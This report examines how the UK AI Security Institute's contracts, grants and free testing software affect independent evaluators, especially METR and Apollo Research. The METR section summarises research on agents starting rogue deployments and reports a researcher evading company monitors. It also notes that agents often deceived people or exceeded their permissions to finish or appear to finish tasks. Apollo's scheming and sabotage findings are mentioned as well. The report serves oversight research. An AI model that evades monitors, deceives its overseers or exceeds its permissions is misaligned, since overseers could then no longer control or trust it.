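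| September 2023 | Trail of Bits | Tests of hacking ability | £406,100 | Find a Tender |
| January 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Sets of tasks for testing models | £232,518 | Contracts Finder |
| January 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Forecasts of AI developments and risks | £66,201 | Contracts Finder |
| February 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber tests and analysis of safeguards | £293,151 | Contracts Finder |
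| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | New attacks on safeguards, and defences | £459,875 | Contracts Finder |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 | Contracts Finder |
| November 2024 | Faculty | Mapping ways round models' safeguards | £298,630 | BidStats |
| December 2024 | Capgemini | "Strategic Business Partner" for developing tests | £1,875,000 | Contracts Finder |
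| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £5,000,000 | Find a Tender |
| January 2026 | RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 | Contracts Finder |

These ten contracts total about £11.3 million, but the list is incomplete. Intelapp's *AISI ChemBio*, an undated listing with no supplier's name, shows another £950,000 for chemistry and biology questions and for experts to grade the answers. The ministry published the notice for the evaluation fund a year after awarding the contract, so some recent purchases may not be public yet.

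AISI's purchases rose from about £1.0 million in the 2023–24 financial year to £4.9 million in 2024–25 and £5.3 million in 2025–26. Its technical staff grew to more than 100 over roughly the same period. If in-house testers had been replacing purchased tests, purchases should have fallen. The comparison is rough because a single contract makes up nearly all of the 2025–26 figure. Purchases that year were also only about 8 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget.

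Some of the money went to organisations that do not specialise in testing models, such as Capgemini, a large consultancy. Leaving out Capgemini, Smarter Society, RAND Europe and the forecasting contract, about £6.7 million paid for tests and attacks on models. If a tester costs a contractor £175,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 13 people for three years. METR and Apollo probably lost between less than one person and about 15 to AISI's hiring, so even in the worst case the purchases could have offset most of the loss for independent evaluators as a group. They would not have offset it for the same evaluators that lost people, and METR is not among the contractors.

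That calculation assumes that contractors hired people for the work. If they moved existing staff onto it, they did less of the research they would have chosen themselves, and total testing rose by less than the work of 13 people.

Short contracts make hiring less likely, because an evaluator can't offer someone a permanent job based on twelve weeks of funding. It can keep its current staff busy or take on freelancers. Rethink Priorities' contract for test tasks ran for about twelve weeks, Capgemini's for a little over three months and Faculty's for four and a half. Five of the ten contracts ended in the last four days of March, when the government's financial year ends, so AISI may have been spending money it would otherwise have lost.

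### The £5 million contract

The July 2025 contract differs in size and in how AISI awarded it. According to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the ministry first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million and then awarded £5 million, without explaining the increase. Eighteen suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms. Rethink Priorities UK, a small company registered in Eastbourne, won the contract.

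Earlier contracts with Trail of Bits, Pattern Labs and Rethink Priorities had one bidder each because the ministry had approached nobody else, so the jump to 18 bidders does not show how much the market has grown. But 17 other suppliers thought they could do the work, far more than the handful of specialised evaluators named in most accounts of the field. Some were presumably consultancies or software firms, but AISI has not published the list.

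AISI gave quality 70 per cent of the marks, price 20 per cent and social value (wider benefits such as local jobs) 10 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, the cheapest bid gets all 20 marks for price, and a bid a quarter more expensive gets 16. The more expensive bidder can make up those four marks by scoring about 6 percentage points higher on quality, so a specialist can beat a cheaper generalist. But if each bid took £10,000 of staff time, the losers spent £170,000 between them, and that £10,000 would be a much heavier burden for a firm of ten people than for Capgemini.

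The notice names the contractor but not the people who did the work, and no other public record appears to name them. Rethink Priorities is a Californian nonprofit that does research on animal welfare, global health and how donors should choose between causes. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) describes the British company as a wholly owned subsidiary, founded in 2023 to employ staff who live in the UK. The whole organisation earned $1.9 million from contracts in 2024. The AISI contract was worth more than three times that, about $6.8 million at the exchange rate of the time.

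Rethink Priorities probably did not do this work in its own departments. It estimated that its research departments and core operations would spend $5.75 million in 2025, less than the value of the contract. None of the departments tests AI models, and the closest, a new AI strategy team, expected to spend $25,000.

A more likely candidate is one of the groups for which Rethink Priorities acts as fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor lends its legal status to a group without its own, receiving donations and signing contracts on the group's behalf. Apollo Research described itself as one of these sponsored groups, and at the end of 2024 Rethink Priorities held $1.94 million for it, more than for any other. However, there is no published evidence linking Apollo to the contract.

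Apollo is the most likely of the known candidates, but the evidence is circumstantial. Testing models is its main business, it is based in London, and it had already worked for AISI. It was also still a sponsored project in July 2025, since Apollo Research (2026) announced only in January 2026 that it was leaving to become a company. But Apollo is known for tests of deception, while this contract covers hacking and autonomy. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* (2025) mentions nine sponsored projects, including the research group Truthful AI, and one of these or a subcontractor could have done the work.

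If Apollo was the contractor, the contract was large enough to change the organisation. Even with 20 staff, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, Apollo would cost £3.5 million a year to run at £175,000 per person, so £5 million would cover about 17 months of all its work. Among AISI's dealings with evaluators, that would be the clearest example of crowding in. If another team did the work, AISI still paid for a lot of testing outside government, but Apollo may have been one of the 17 unsuccessful bidders.

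The evidence for Apollo's earlier work for AISI is firmer. Apollo Research wrote in May 2024 that AISI had contracted it to build tests of deceptive ability together with the institute's staff, which was joint development in Thurnherr and colleagues' terms. This work may have been done under the contract for test tasks that began in January 2024. Find Tender's *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024) records that the ministry bought the tasks from Rethink Priorities without competition because nobody else could supply them. The notice does not name Apollo, but the timing, the task and Apollo's sponsor fit. At the same £175,000 a year per person, the extended price would have paid about six people for the twelve weeks, when Apollo had at most 15 full-time staff.

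### Gifts, bounties and research grants

AISI has also donated to METR, which lists the institute among its donors without giving an amount. One advantage of a donation over a contract is that the evaluator decides what to work on. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, so a government donor also widens its narrow range of possible supporters. METR also sells some work to the EU's AI Office, and describes that contract as a small part of its income.

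The evaluation fund is something between a donation and a contract. AISI wrote in its notice for the fund, listed by Contracts Finder (2025), that it needed outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite." It paid Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer the fund from October 2024 to March 2025. That is far too much for five months of administration alone, so most of it probably went to the people who built the tests, who are not named in the notice. According to the AI Security Institute, it also opened a bounty programme in November 2024 that pays outsiders for tests that meet its requirements. The dates suggest that the fund paid for the bounties, but AISI does not appear to have confirmed this.

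A bounty costs the buyer little, but entrants risk working unpaid. Suppose a bounty pays £15,000, writing the test takes £8,000 of someone's time, and one entry in three succeeds. The average entrant then earns £5,000 for £8,000 of work. A student or hobbyist may not mind, because the attempt teaches them something and might lead to a job. A small evaluator with salaries to pay would do better to spend the time on a contract. Bounties are therefore more likely to bring new people into testing than to support existing organisations. In the displacement model, this means they affect s, the supply of testers.

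AISI describes the Capgemini contract as part of an effort to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" (Contracts Finder, 2025). Capgemini is a large consultancy and hardly needs that support. The contract could still have helped evaluators if Capgemini subcontracted some of the work to them, but nothing public shows whether it did.

AISI's grants for alignment research are much larger than its known purchases of tests. It puts its Alignment Project at £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. The £27 million is more than twice the total of the ten contracts in the table. It should not be counted as support for independent evaluators, since alignment research is different work from testing models. The grants may even make it harder for evaluators to hire, because researchers who do good alignment work can often test models too, and a generous grant gives them a reason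 to stay at a university. A smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, is closer to testing. It offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research that could include evaluations, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

### Free software

AISI released Inspect, its free testing software, in May 2024. An evaluator without such a tool has to write its own programs to send questions to a model, give it tools, record what it does and grade the results. Apollo reported that month that it had built its own software for this and was still extending it. Apollo later adopted Inspect, and METR moved its tests of long tasks from its own system to Inspect.

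Testing software costs about the same to build whether its owner runs five tests a year or a hundred, so sharing it helps small evaluators most. Suppose the software costs £300,000 to write and £75,000 a year to maintain, which averages £175,000 a year over three years. An evaluator that runs five tests a year would pay £35,000 a test. If learning and adapting Inspect costs £25,000 a year instead, the evaluator would pay £5,000 a test, saving £30,000. A developer that runs a hundred tests a year would save £1,500 a test.

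A saving of £30,000 would cut the price of a £300,000 test by a tenth. Software can't save much more than that, because most of the money pays for experts on subjects like viruses or power networks, and for the weeks they spend getting a model to show its full ability. But it does make it easier for new evaluators to start, because a group of three or four people with one good idea for a test no longer needs an engineer to build the software to run it. Established evaluators have lower costs but face somewhat more competition. Developers can also use Inspect for free, which makes it easier for them to do without outside evaluators.

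Inspect is a free competitor to companies that sell similar software. A company that charges £40,000 a year will keep its customers only if its product saves them at least £40,000 more than Inspect does. It might still sell hosting, technical support or better security built on top of Inspect, but the state has taken over the supply of the basic product. This is crowding out in the strict sense, although it harms software sellers rather than evaluators, and one person's use of the code doesn't leave less for others. Sharing software can also weaken independent testing. When METR, Apollo and AISI all run their tests on the same software, an error in it can affect all their results, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the results are right.

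### Who should do which tests

AISI follows no published rule in deciding when to hire and when to buy, but researchers have proposed some. Stein and colleagues would give the most safety-critical tests to public bodies and the rest to a supervised private market. As Thurnherr and colleagues summarise the argument, governments in other industries both carry out high-risk audits and judge the results, but too much government involvement can make a testing regime inefficient. A state could keep the final judgement on a dangerous capability while paying an outsider to run the test.

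Under this scheme, an evaluator would lose little demand if its speciality is neither secret nor very dangerous, but one that tests whether models can help with biological weapons could lose most of its customers. The state would also be hiring for the jobs that the fewest people are qualified to do, so independent evaluators in those areas would be hurt most by losing staff.

Thurnherr and colleagues adapt the same framework to the narrower question of who should develop tests. Their memo, linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative through co-author Robert Trager, refers to nine criteria but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the relevant expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how strongly the test's developer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it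 costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can check it. A government would first use the criteria to identify who can build a test, then choose among them by speed, independence and how likely it is to notice a bad test.

For example, they say a state institute should build a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because that test needs classified information and deep access. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology. They recommend the same for tests of hacking ability that need no special access, because plenty of people outside government already have the expertise.

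AISI's purchases fit these recommendations fairly well. It bought cyber tests from Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs and biology questions from outside suppliers, and its largest contract covers hacking. Under this scheme, an institute crowds out evaluators only where secrecy or access leaves it little choice, and it crowds them in elsewhere. But the scheme depends on funding. Thurnherr and colleagues think governments might have to bear some of evaluators' costs for the next two to four years, for example by funding projects or taking on their legal liability, and hope a private market will then support itself. People from Apollo and from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, co-wrote the memo, and both organisations would benefit from that spending.

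The British government set out its own plan for the private market in September 2025, in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The plan covers all independent checking of AI systems, most of which does not involve frontier models. A typical job might be testing recruitment software for bias. The government promised an £11 million innovation fund. It also promised a group of experts to draw up a code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need, as steps towards a recognised profession.

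For evaluators of frontier models, the roadmap would mainly affect the supply of people. A recognised profession gives newcomers a reason to train, which would raise s, and people who learn to audit ordinary AI products could later move on to frontier models. If the profession eventually requires certificates, s could fall instead, since a security engineer who can start useful work within two weeks might have to spend months qualifying first. The roadmap does not oblige developers to buy tests, so it does not change how AISI's free testing affects demand.

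### The risk of a single customer

An evaluator that works for AISI depends less on AI companies but more on AISI. For example, an evaluator might have 20 staff, costs of £3.5 million a year and six months' spending in reserve, the minimum that Apollo aimed for. If AISI provides a fifth of its income and suddenly stops, the reserve lasts two and a half years. It lasts one year if AISI provides half, and seven and a half months if AISI provides four-fifths. One £5 million contract could raise AISI's share of such an evaluator's income from a fifth to four-fifths.

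Evaluators that depend on AISI's contracts would also be a poor safeguard against the budget cuts that Thurnherr and colleagues worry about, because a cut to AISI's budget would reduce their income too. They would be badly placed to criticise AISI's methods or to publish a result that embarrassed ministers. A dominant government customer could therefore have the kind of undue influence that Adan and colleagues fear from developers.

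Selling a test to AISI can also create a competitor. According to Contracts Finder, Pattern Labs' second contract allowed for the company to deliver reports, working code for new attacks, and sets of harmful requests that models should refuse. AISI can then use such material to test many models without charging developers. The published notice does not cover who owns the rights, which determines whether Pattern Labs may still sell the same attacks elsewhere.

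SecureBio has more varied sources of income. Its *2025 in Review* mentions a research contract with CAISI, a share in a contract for the EU's AI Office, grants from an industry body, and tests that it licenses to several developers. Licensing lets SecureBio sell the same test more than once, and no single government could shut SecureBio down by cancelling a contract.

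## METR: a nonprofit that takes no payment from AI companies

METR tests frontier models without charge and relies almost entirely on donations, so a government institute can harm it only by affecting its staff, its access to models or its donors.

### From a project inside ARC to a separate nonprofit

METR is older than any state institute. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022, and it grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In March 2023, eight months before Britain opened AISI, ARC published an account of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude (listed in METR's *Research*). The project, then called ARC Evals, announced that September that it would leave ARC and became METR in December, according to METR's *Updates*.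 That month it offered bounties for test tasks, nearly a year before AISI opened its own bounty programme.

State institutes therefore can't explain why METR exists, though they might explain some of its later growth. The 2024 statement *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said METR had run only informal pilots with AI companies and had no formal access agreements. It also invited people to help METR support "government or other auditors" in using tests METR had designed. METR evidently saw governments as users of its methods at the time.

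METR's 2024 payroll gives a rough idea of its size. It paid $4.1 million in salaries, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filing. METR paid the eleven paid people named in the filing an average of about $189,000. The payroll would cover about 22 people at that average, or about 28 if everyone else earned $120,000. In 2026, METR had about 35 employees before its August funding announcement, according to Business Standard, citing Business Insider. By October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Its website lists 25 technical staff, about a quarter of AISI's number.

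METR has therefore grown less than about twofold since 2024, while AISI's technical staff more than tripled. On its own, this is weak evidence of crowding out, since AISI started later and had a government budget.

### The funding rule

METR refuses payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it also refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. In a 2025 fundraising post, Barnes said that METR would accept gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all such gifts. This rule is probably expensive, because many of the rich people who worry about AI work for these companies.

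AI companies do give METR free use of their models, for general research and for tests of particular models. METR calls the amount significant but doesn't put a price on it. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, so if that year's free usage would have cost $2 million at list prices, the companies it tests would have supplied about a fifth of its resources. Refusing the companies' money protects METR from losing income when it criticises them, but a company that took offence at a report could still end METR's free access without breaking any contract. Barnes acknowledged this kind of pressure when she wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

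The rule also changes how a developer responds to a free state test. In the earlier example, a developer cancelled a $300,000 private test once it could get a free state test of the same risk. If METR were the private tester, the developer would pay only $50,000 to host the test. A second opinion is worth $100,000 to the developer, so it would take both tests.

METR can still lose access if the developer can host only one tester. Neither tester is cheaper, and the developer may choose the government because it wants good relations with a body that could one day regulate it. METR's income would not change.

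### What donors have given

Donors have so far been increasingly generous to METR. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million in 2024 for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. METR's other supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, several people at the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI.

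| Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.6 million | Contributions METR reported to the tax authorities |
| October 2024 | About $17 million | METR's share of the Audacious Project funding |
| Late 2025 | About $15 million | What METR said it could use in 2026 |
| February to August 2026 | About $71 million | New commitments from donors |

The rows can't simply be added up, because some money may appear in more than one. The $13.6 million may include some of the $17 million from Audacious, though it can't include all of it. METR's 2024 surplus exactly equals its net assets at the end of the year, so this legal entity began the year with no net assets. Six of the named staff received part of their pay from a related organisation, presumably ARC, so some of the 2024 contributions may be money that donors had given earlier for the same work.

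The $15 million comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year. It lists three main lines of work: assessing risk at companies, measuring models' capabilities, and monitoring models for bad behaviour. METR thought each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The total would have been nearly twice METR's 2024 spending, so the request was already ambitious.

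METR's annual funding may have grown much less than the fivefold increase suggested by CNBC's comparison of the $71 million with the $13.6 million. The $71 million may cover several years, and METR's announcement gave no payment schedule. Spread over three years, it would be about $24 million a year, less than twice the 2024 figure. Over five years, it would be about $14 million a year, barely more than in 2024. Other gifts will add to these amounts. Even if the payments take five years, METR has more secure funding than it had at the end of 2024, when its net assets would have covered about eight months' work.

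### More money than recruits

In 2025, Barnes wrote that METR's work was limited mainly by the difficulty of hiring excellent researchers and engineers, partly because it lacked money, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering." In 2026 she told Business Insider that METR had raised a lot of money and that the problem was talent. Government hiring looks more dangerous to an evaluator short of talent than to Apollo in 2024, which could find people but could not pay them enough.

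But there is little sign that AISI is the reason. Barnes said in 2025 that METR competed directly with AI companies for talent, and she didn't mention governments. METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 in 2024, and its advertised salaries reached $503,000 by 2026. That top salary is more than two and a half times AISI's pay ceiling, which didn't change, so AISI can't have led METR to raise pay.

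The recruits METR describes did not come from state institutes either. Tom Cunningham, an economist, came from OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, others came from leading PhD programmes, and METR hired some of its contractors as employees. Such newcomers add to the supply of testers. This is only moderately good evidence, because METR would probably not mention candidates who had chosen a government job instead in an account written for donors.

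METR's new funding also weakens the earlier assumption that d, the elasticity of other employers' demand for staff, is 1. METR can now match a rise in salaries without cutting jobs, so its d is probably well below 1. Evaluators with less money then bear more of any loss from state hiring. METR's hiring affects them in the same way as AISI's, and a nonprofit offering half a million dollars is harder for Apollo to compete with than AISI is.

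### Whether state funding drives donors away

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary charities. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much of a service exists, so they cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government adds. Donors who also value the act of giving cut their gifts by less. Using data on more than 8,000 charities, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) that a government grant reduced private gifts by about 75 per cent of its value. Most of the fall occurred because charities put less effort into raising money once they had the grant.

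On those numbers, a $1 million grant from AISI would reduce other gifts to METR by $750,000. But METR doesn't seem to have relaxed its fundraising. Barnes asked for donations in 2025, METR asked again at the end of that year, and the $71 million followed. AISI's donation, whose size is unknown, may also have been too small to have much effect.

Andreoni and Payne studied grants to a charity, but the greater threat to METR is that AISI does similar work itself. The best evidence on that threat is what donors say about their reasons for giving. The clearest statement comes from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues that AISI, CAISI and the EU's AI Office all need outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates," and treats the existence of state institutes as a reason to fund independent evaluators.

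Its fund made three grants for evaluation in those six months, worth $763,000 together. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000, both for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office wanted before its enforcement powers began in August. The EvalEval Coalition, which has built a common format for test results that CAISI has adopted, received $63,000. A British think tank received a further $100,000 to defend the country's AI safety policy, including AISI, against political neglect. That money could have gone to testers, but it was only about 9 per cent of the total.

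Donors like Founders Pledge may even relieve governments of costs. If Founders Pledge pays for tests that the AI Office needs, the EU has less reason to pay for them. Evaluators still get the work, but the donor pays for a public duty with money that other independent projects might have used.

A prospective donor replied to Barnes's post that METR did great work but was probably not the best choice for effective altruists, people who try to give where their money does the most good. The donor thought the Audacious funding showed that METR could raise money elsewhere. Here a large private gift, rather than AISI, was discouraging smaller gifts, in much the way that critics fear government money will.

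Large donors have continued to fund independent evaluation since AISI opened. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded AI safety, gave RAND $10 million over three years for its part of Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. By then AISI had been open for nearly two years, and Canary already had its Audacious funding.

Most donors never explain why they decided against a gift, so some may have concluded that AISI made METR unnecessary. The $71 million doesn't rule this out, because fast progress in AI could have raised donations despite such doubts. But if AISI had deterred many donors, the effect should have been visible in METR's fundraising by 2026, and it is not.

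### Work for governments

METR has one known government client. It advises the EU's AI Office, under a technical assistance contract, on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR's 2024 tax filing reports no income from services, so the payments probably began later. Companies that give METR access might share less with it because of the contract, since the AI Office gained powers in August 2026 to enforce rules on them. METR refuses payment from AI companies but not from governments, and a contract of this kind would matter more if it grew.

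Most of METR's other help to governments has been free. It belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST and to California's cybersecurity task force, and it has commented on several drafts of American rules and guidance, including the US institute's 2024 guidance on preventing the misuse of AI models. METR also lists AISI as a partner. AISI has used MALT, a METR dataset of cases in which models behaved in ways that undermine tests, to check how reliably automated monitors detect such behaviour.

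Software has also gone in both directions between METR and government. METR uses AISI's Inspect, and in 2026 it released Hawk, a free platform for running tests on a very large scale, with at least one government unit among the intended users. An evaluator that sold tests would be helping a competitor by releasing such a platform, but METR doesn't sell tests, so it loses nothing when a government runs more of them.

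### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission.

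METR asked whether agents could do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. To measure ability, it used six sets of tests, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from breaking into METR's computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did well where checking their progress took little effort, and they could finish some software projects that take experts weeks. They were much weaker at stealth and at predicting how an opponent would react.

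To assess agents' motives, METR relied mainly on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Agents given hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power.

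The companies' monitoring worked partly because the models had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, and monitors could read that reasoning. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model got past its monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits that warning fairly well, although OpenAI had started the agents itself, in a test of their hacking ability.

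An obvious weakness of the evidence is that the companies decided what to hand over. METR sent each company a private report and says it gave the companies a say over the non-public evidence. METR could not have compelled any company to take part, so one that disliked the likely conclusion could have refused. All four agreed, which suggests that they valued METR's judgement or feared that refusing would look bad, but METR can't be sure what they left out.

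### What METR does that AISI does not

AISI mostly tests models and their safeguards. The Frontier Risk Report assessed four companies at once, including models they had not released, and AISI does not appear to have published anything comparable. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate for managing risk, because a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. It now wants to assess each company periodically and combine the results into a public judgement on the whole industry. A state institute could do the same, but its verdict on a named company would look like an official finding, which ministers might not want to make without a law authorising it.

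METR also publishes reviews of companies' own safety arguments. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, saying where it agreed and disagreed with the company. It can also choose its research subjects without considering what a client or a minister wants. In one randomised trial, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without, and the tools slowed them down. METR later began a larger trial with about 40 developers, but found the method had become unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February.

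METR's specialities have little to do with chemical or biological attacks, so it hardly competes with AISI there. The two overlap most in testing what agents can do on their own, which METR has done since it was part of ARC and which AISI included in its £5 million contract of July 2025.

METR's own explanation for its interest in whole companies is more convincing than the idea that it is retreating from a field the state has entered. By early 2026 its newest set of long tasks was already too easy for the best models, and harder tasks take a long time to build, with or without AISI. METR has also continued its older work, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

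## Apollo Research: from nonprofit to company

Apollo Research is a better case than METR for finding out whether state institutes take customers from independent evaluators, because Apollo sells work to AI companies while METR gives its tests away. Apollo began as a nonprofit project funded mainly by donations, and in January 2026 it became a company that sells software as well as testing models. Free government testing may have left it unable to support itself by testing alone. But developers may also have wanted more from Apollo than a state institute would give them, and Apollo may have needed investors to provide it.

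### Living on donations

Apollo specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend and hides this from them. It launched in London at the end of May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, about five months before AISI opened. In its launch post, Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year, and said it could use another $7 million to $10 million. It paid less than competing employers and planned to raise salaries as it grew.

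Apollo was already thinking about becoming a company. It said the decision would depend on how much donors gave and on whether it could find a product that both made money and made AI safer. It worried that selling audits for profit would give it bad incentives, and ideally it wanted all its money to come from donors or the public sector. One reader asked why it had started as a nonprofit, since audits would probably be very lucrative.

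A year later, Apollo had 15 staff, support from seven donors and two commercial contracts. One contract was probably with AISI, for tests of models' ability to deceive. The other may have been with an AI company, since Apollo had tested an OpenAI fine-tuning service and advised a developer on its safety policy.

In its review of that first year, Apollo Research wrote that it was "concerned about the current trajectory of the third-party evaluation ecosystem" and wanted evaluators to become self-sustaining, but it did not explain its concern. The main outside difficulty it described was a shortage of money, which took up its leaders' time and made hiring harder, and it listed AISI as a partner. Apollo may still have had government competition in mind, since AISI was hiring in the same city and had just released its free testing software.

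By December 2024 Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024). It had hired five more people in six months, all its first choices, which would have brought its staff to about 20 if nobody left. If AISI had often been outbidding Apollo for hires, some of its first choices would probably have turned it down. But five is a small number, and people who preferred AISI may never have applied.

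In 2024, Apollo earned commercial income from governments and AI companies but did not publish the amounts. It still paid salaries that it called uncompetitive, and its leaders still spent a lot of time on fundraising, looking for donors who would each commit at least $1 million every year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes one grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023.

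That grant was probably worth most of a year's spending. Apollo said it kept an average of nine months' spending in reserve in the second half of 2024. Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, held $1.94 million for it at the end of that year. If that was its whole reserve, Apollo was spending about $2.6 million a year. An organisation of that size can lose months of work if one large donor decides late.

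### Becoming a company

At the end of 2024, Apollo apparently still expected to be a nonprofit. Its American foundation had just gained nonprofit status, and Apollo planned to leave Rethink Priorities early in 2025. It announced its departure about a year later than planned and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors may weigh against shareholders' profits.

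Apollo Research said it changed from a nonprofit to a company mainly because AI companies increasingly wanted its safety research and evaluations, and it expected that a nonprofit would find it hard to serve them at scale. It also thought that AI safety would become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave a fuller argument in *The case for AGI safety products*. He thinks that companies using AI agents will need tools to oversee them, much as they now need computer security, which accounts for about 5 to 10 per cent of spending on information technology. He also expects safety research to need far more computing power as AI systems take over parts of the work, and suggests it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027. The lower figure is about four times what Apollo seems to have spent in total in 2024.

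The longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, on the forum LessWrong, discusses where such money might come from. Hobbhahn guesses that venture capital moves much faster than philanthropy on average, and notes that the most influential organisations in almost any field have been companies or governments, rarely nonprofits. He admits that nobody has yet shown in practice that demand for safety monitoring will be broad. He also calls safety products "an actively bad idea" if what customers pay for is too far from what reduces extreme risks, because the company would drift towards work that matters less.

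A reader objected that good monitors make AI agents more reliable and therefore more profitable, which could speed up the development of dangerous models. Someone on Apollo's side agreed that good monitors might make consumer uses of AI more effective, but argued that monitors were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at AI companies already work full time to improve.

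The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to accept, but it did not publish the amount.

Apollo has tried to keep its investors from changing its purpose. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. The board currently has three seats, one of them held by a mission director. The other directors could outvote the mission directors on this board or on a six-seat one, unless the company's rules give mission directors powers that Apollo hasn't described. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. He had been an official adviser to Apollo since at least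 April 2024, so he knows its work well but isn't a complete outsider.

The company also had to pay for research that donors had funded. It bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm it had hired. The nonprofit plans to spend its remaining money on its original purposes, such as helping other evaluators, studying scheming, and working on policy for AI systems that escape human control. Donors will continue to pay for part of the company's policy work and some of its research.

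### What Apollo sells and what it tests

Apollo's main product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software with little supervision. These agents can leak passwords, go beyond what the user asked for, or claim to have finished work they haven't done. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes an early version that searched large numbers of agents' activity records for failures and ranked the failures by importance. At that point the company was still looking for partners with records to analyse.

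Watcher now has two parts, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Watcher Live follows an agent as it works and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze examines past and current activity to help a company find out what went wrong. Security staff set limits that agents may not cross, and engineers can adjust the rest. In a later job advert, Apollo Research wrote that many organisations use Watcher, but did not name them or say what they pay.

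Apollo says that selling to ordinary companies also helps its research, because it can see how agents fail in real use. Half of its monitoring team does research and the other half builds the product. Apollo intends to publish what the team learns so that AI companies can improve their own monitors. Some of the early money for this research came from a fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Apollo for building monitors that detect scheming without access to a model's internals.

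Apollo still tests frontier models. In February 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tests of sabotaging AI research, better than people did, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. That month it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's new investors evidently didn't stop it from publishing an awkward result or refusing to assess a model, although a refusal embarrasses a developer less than a bad report.

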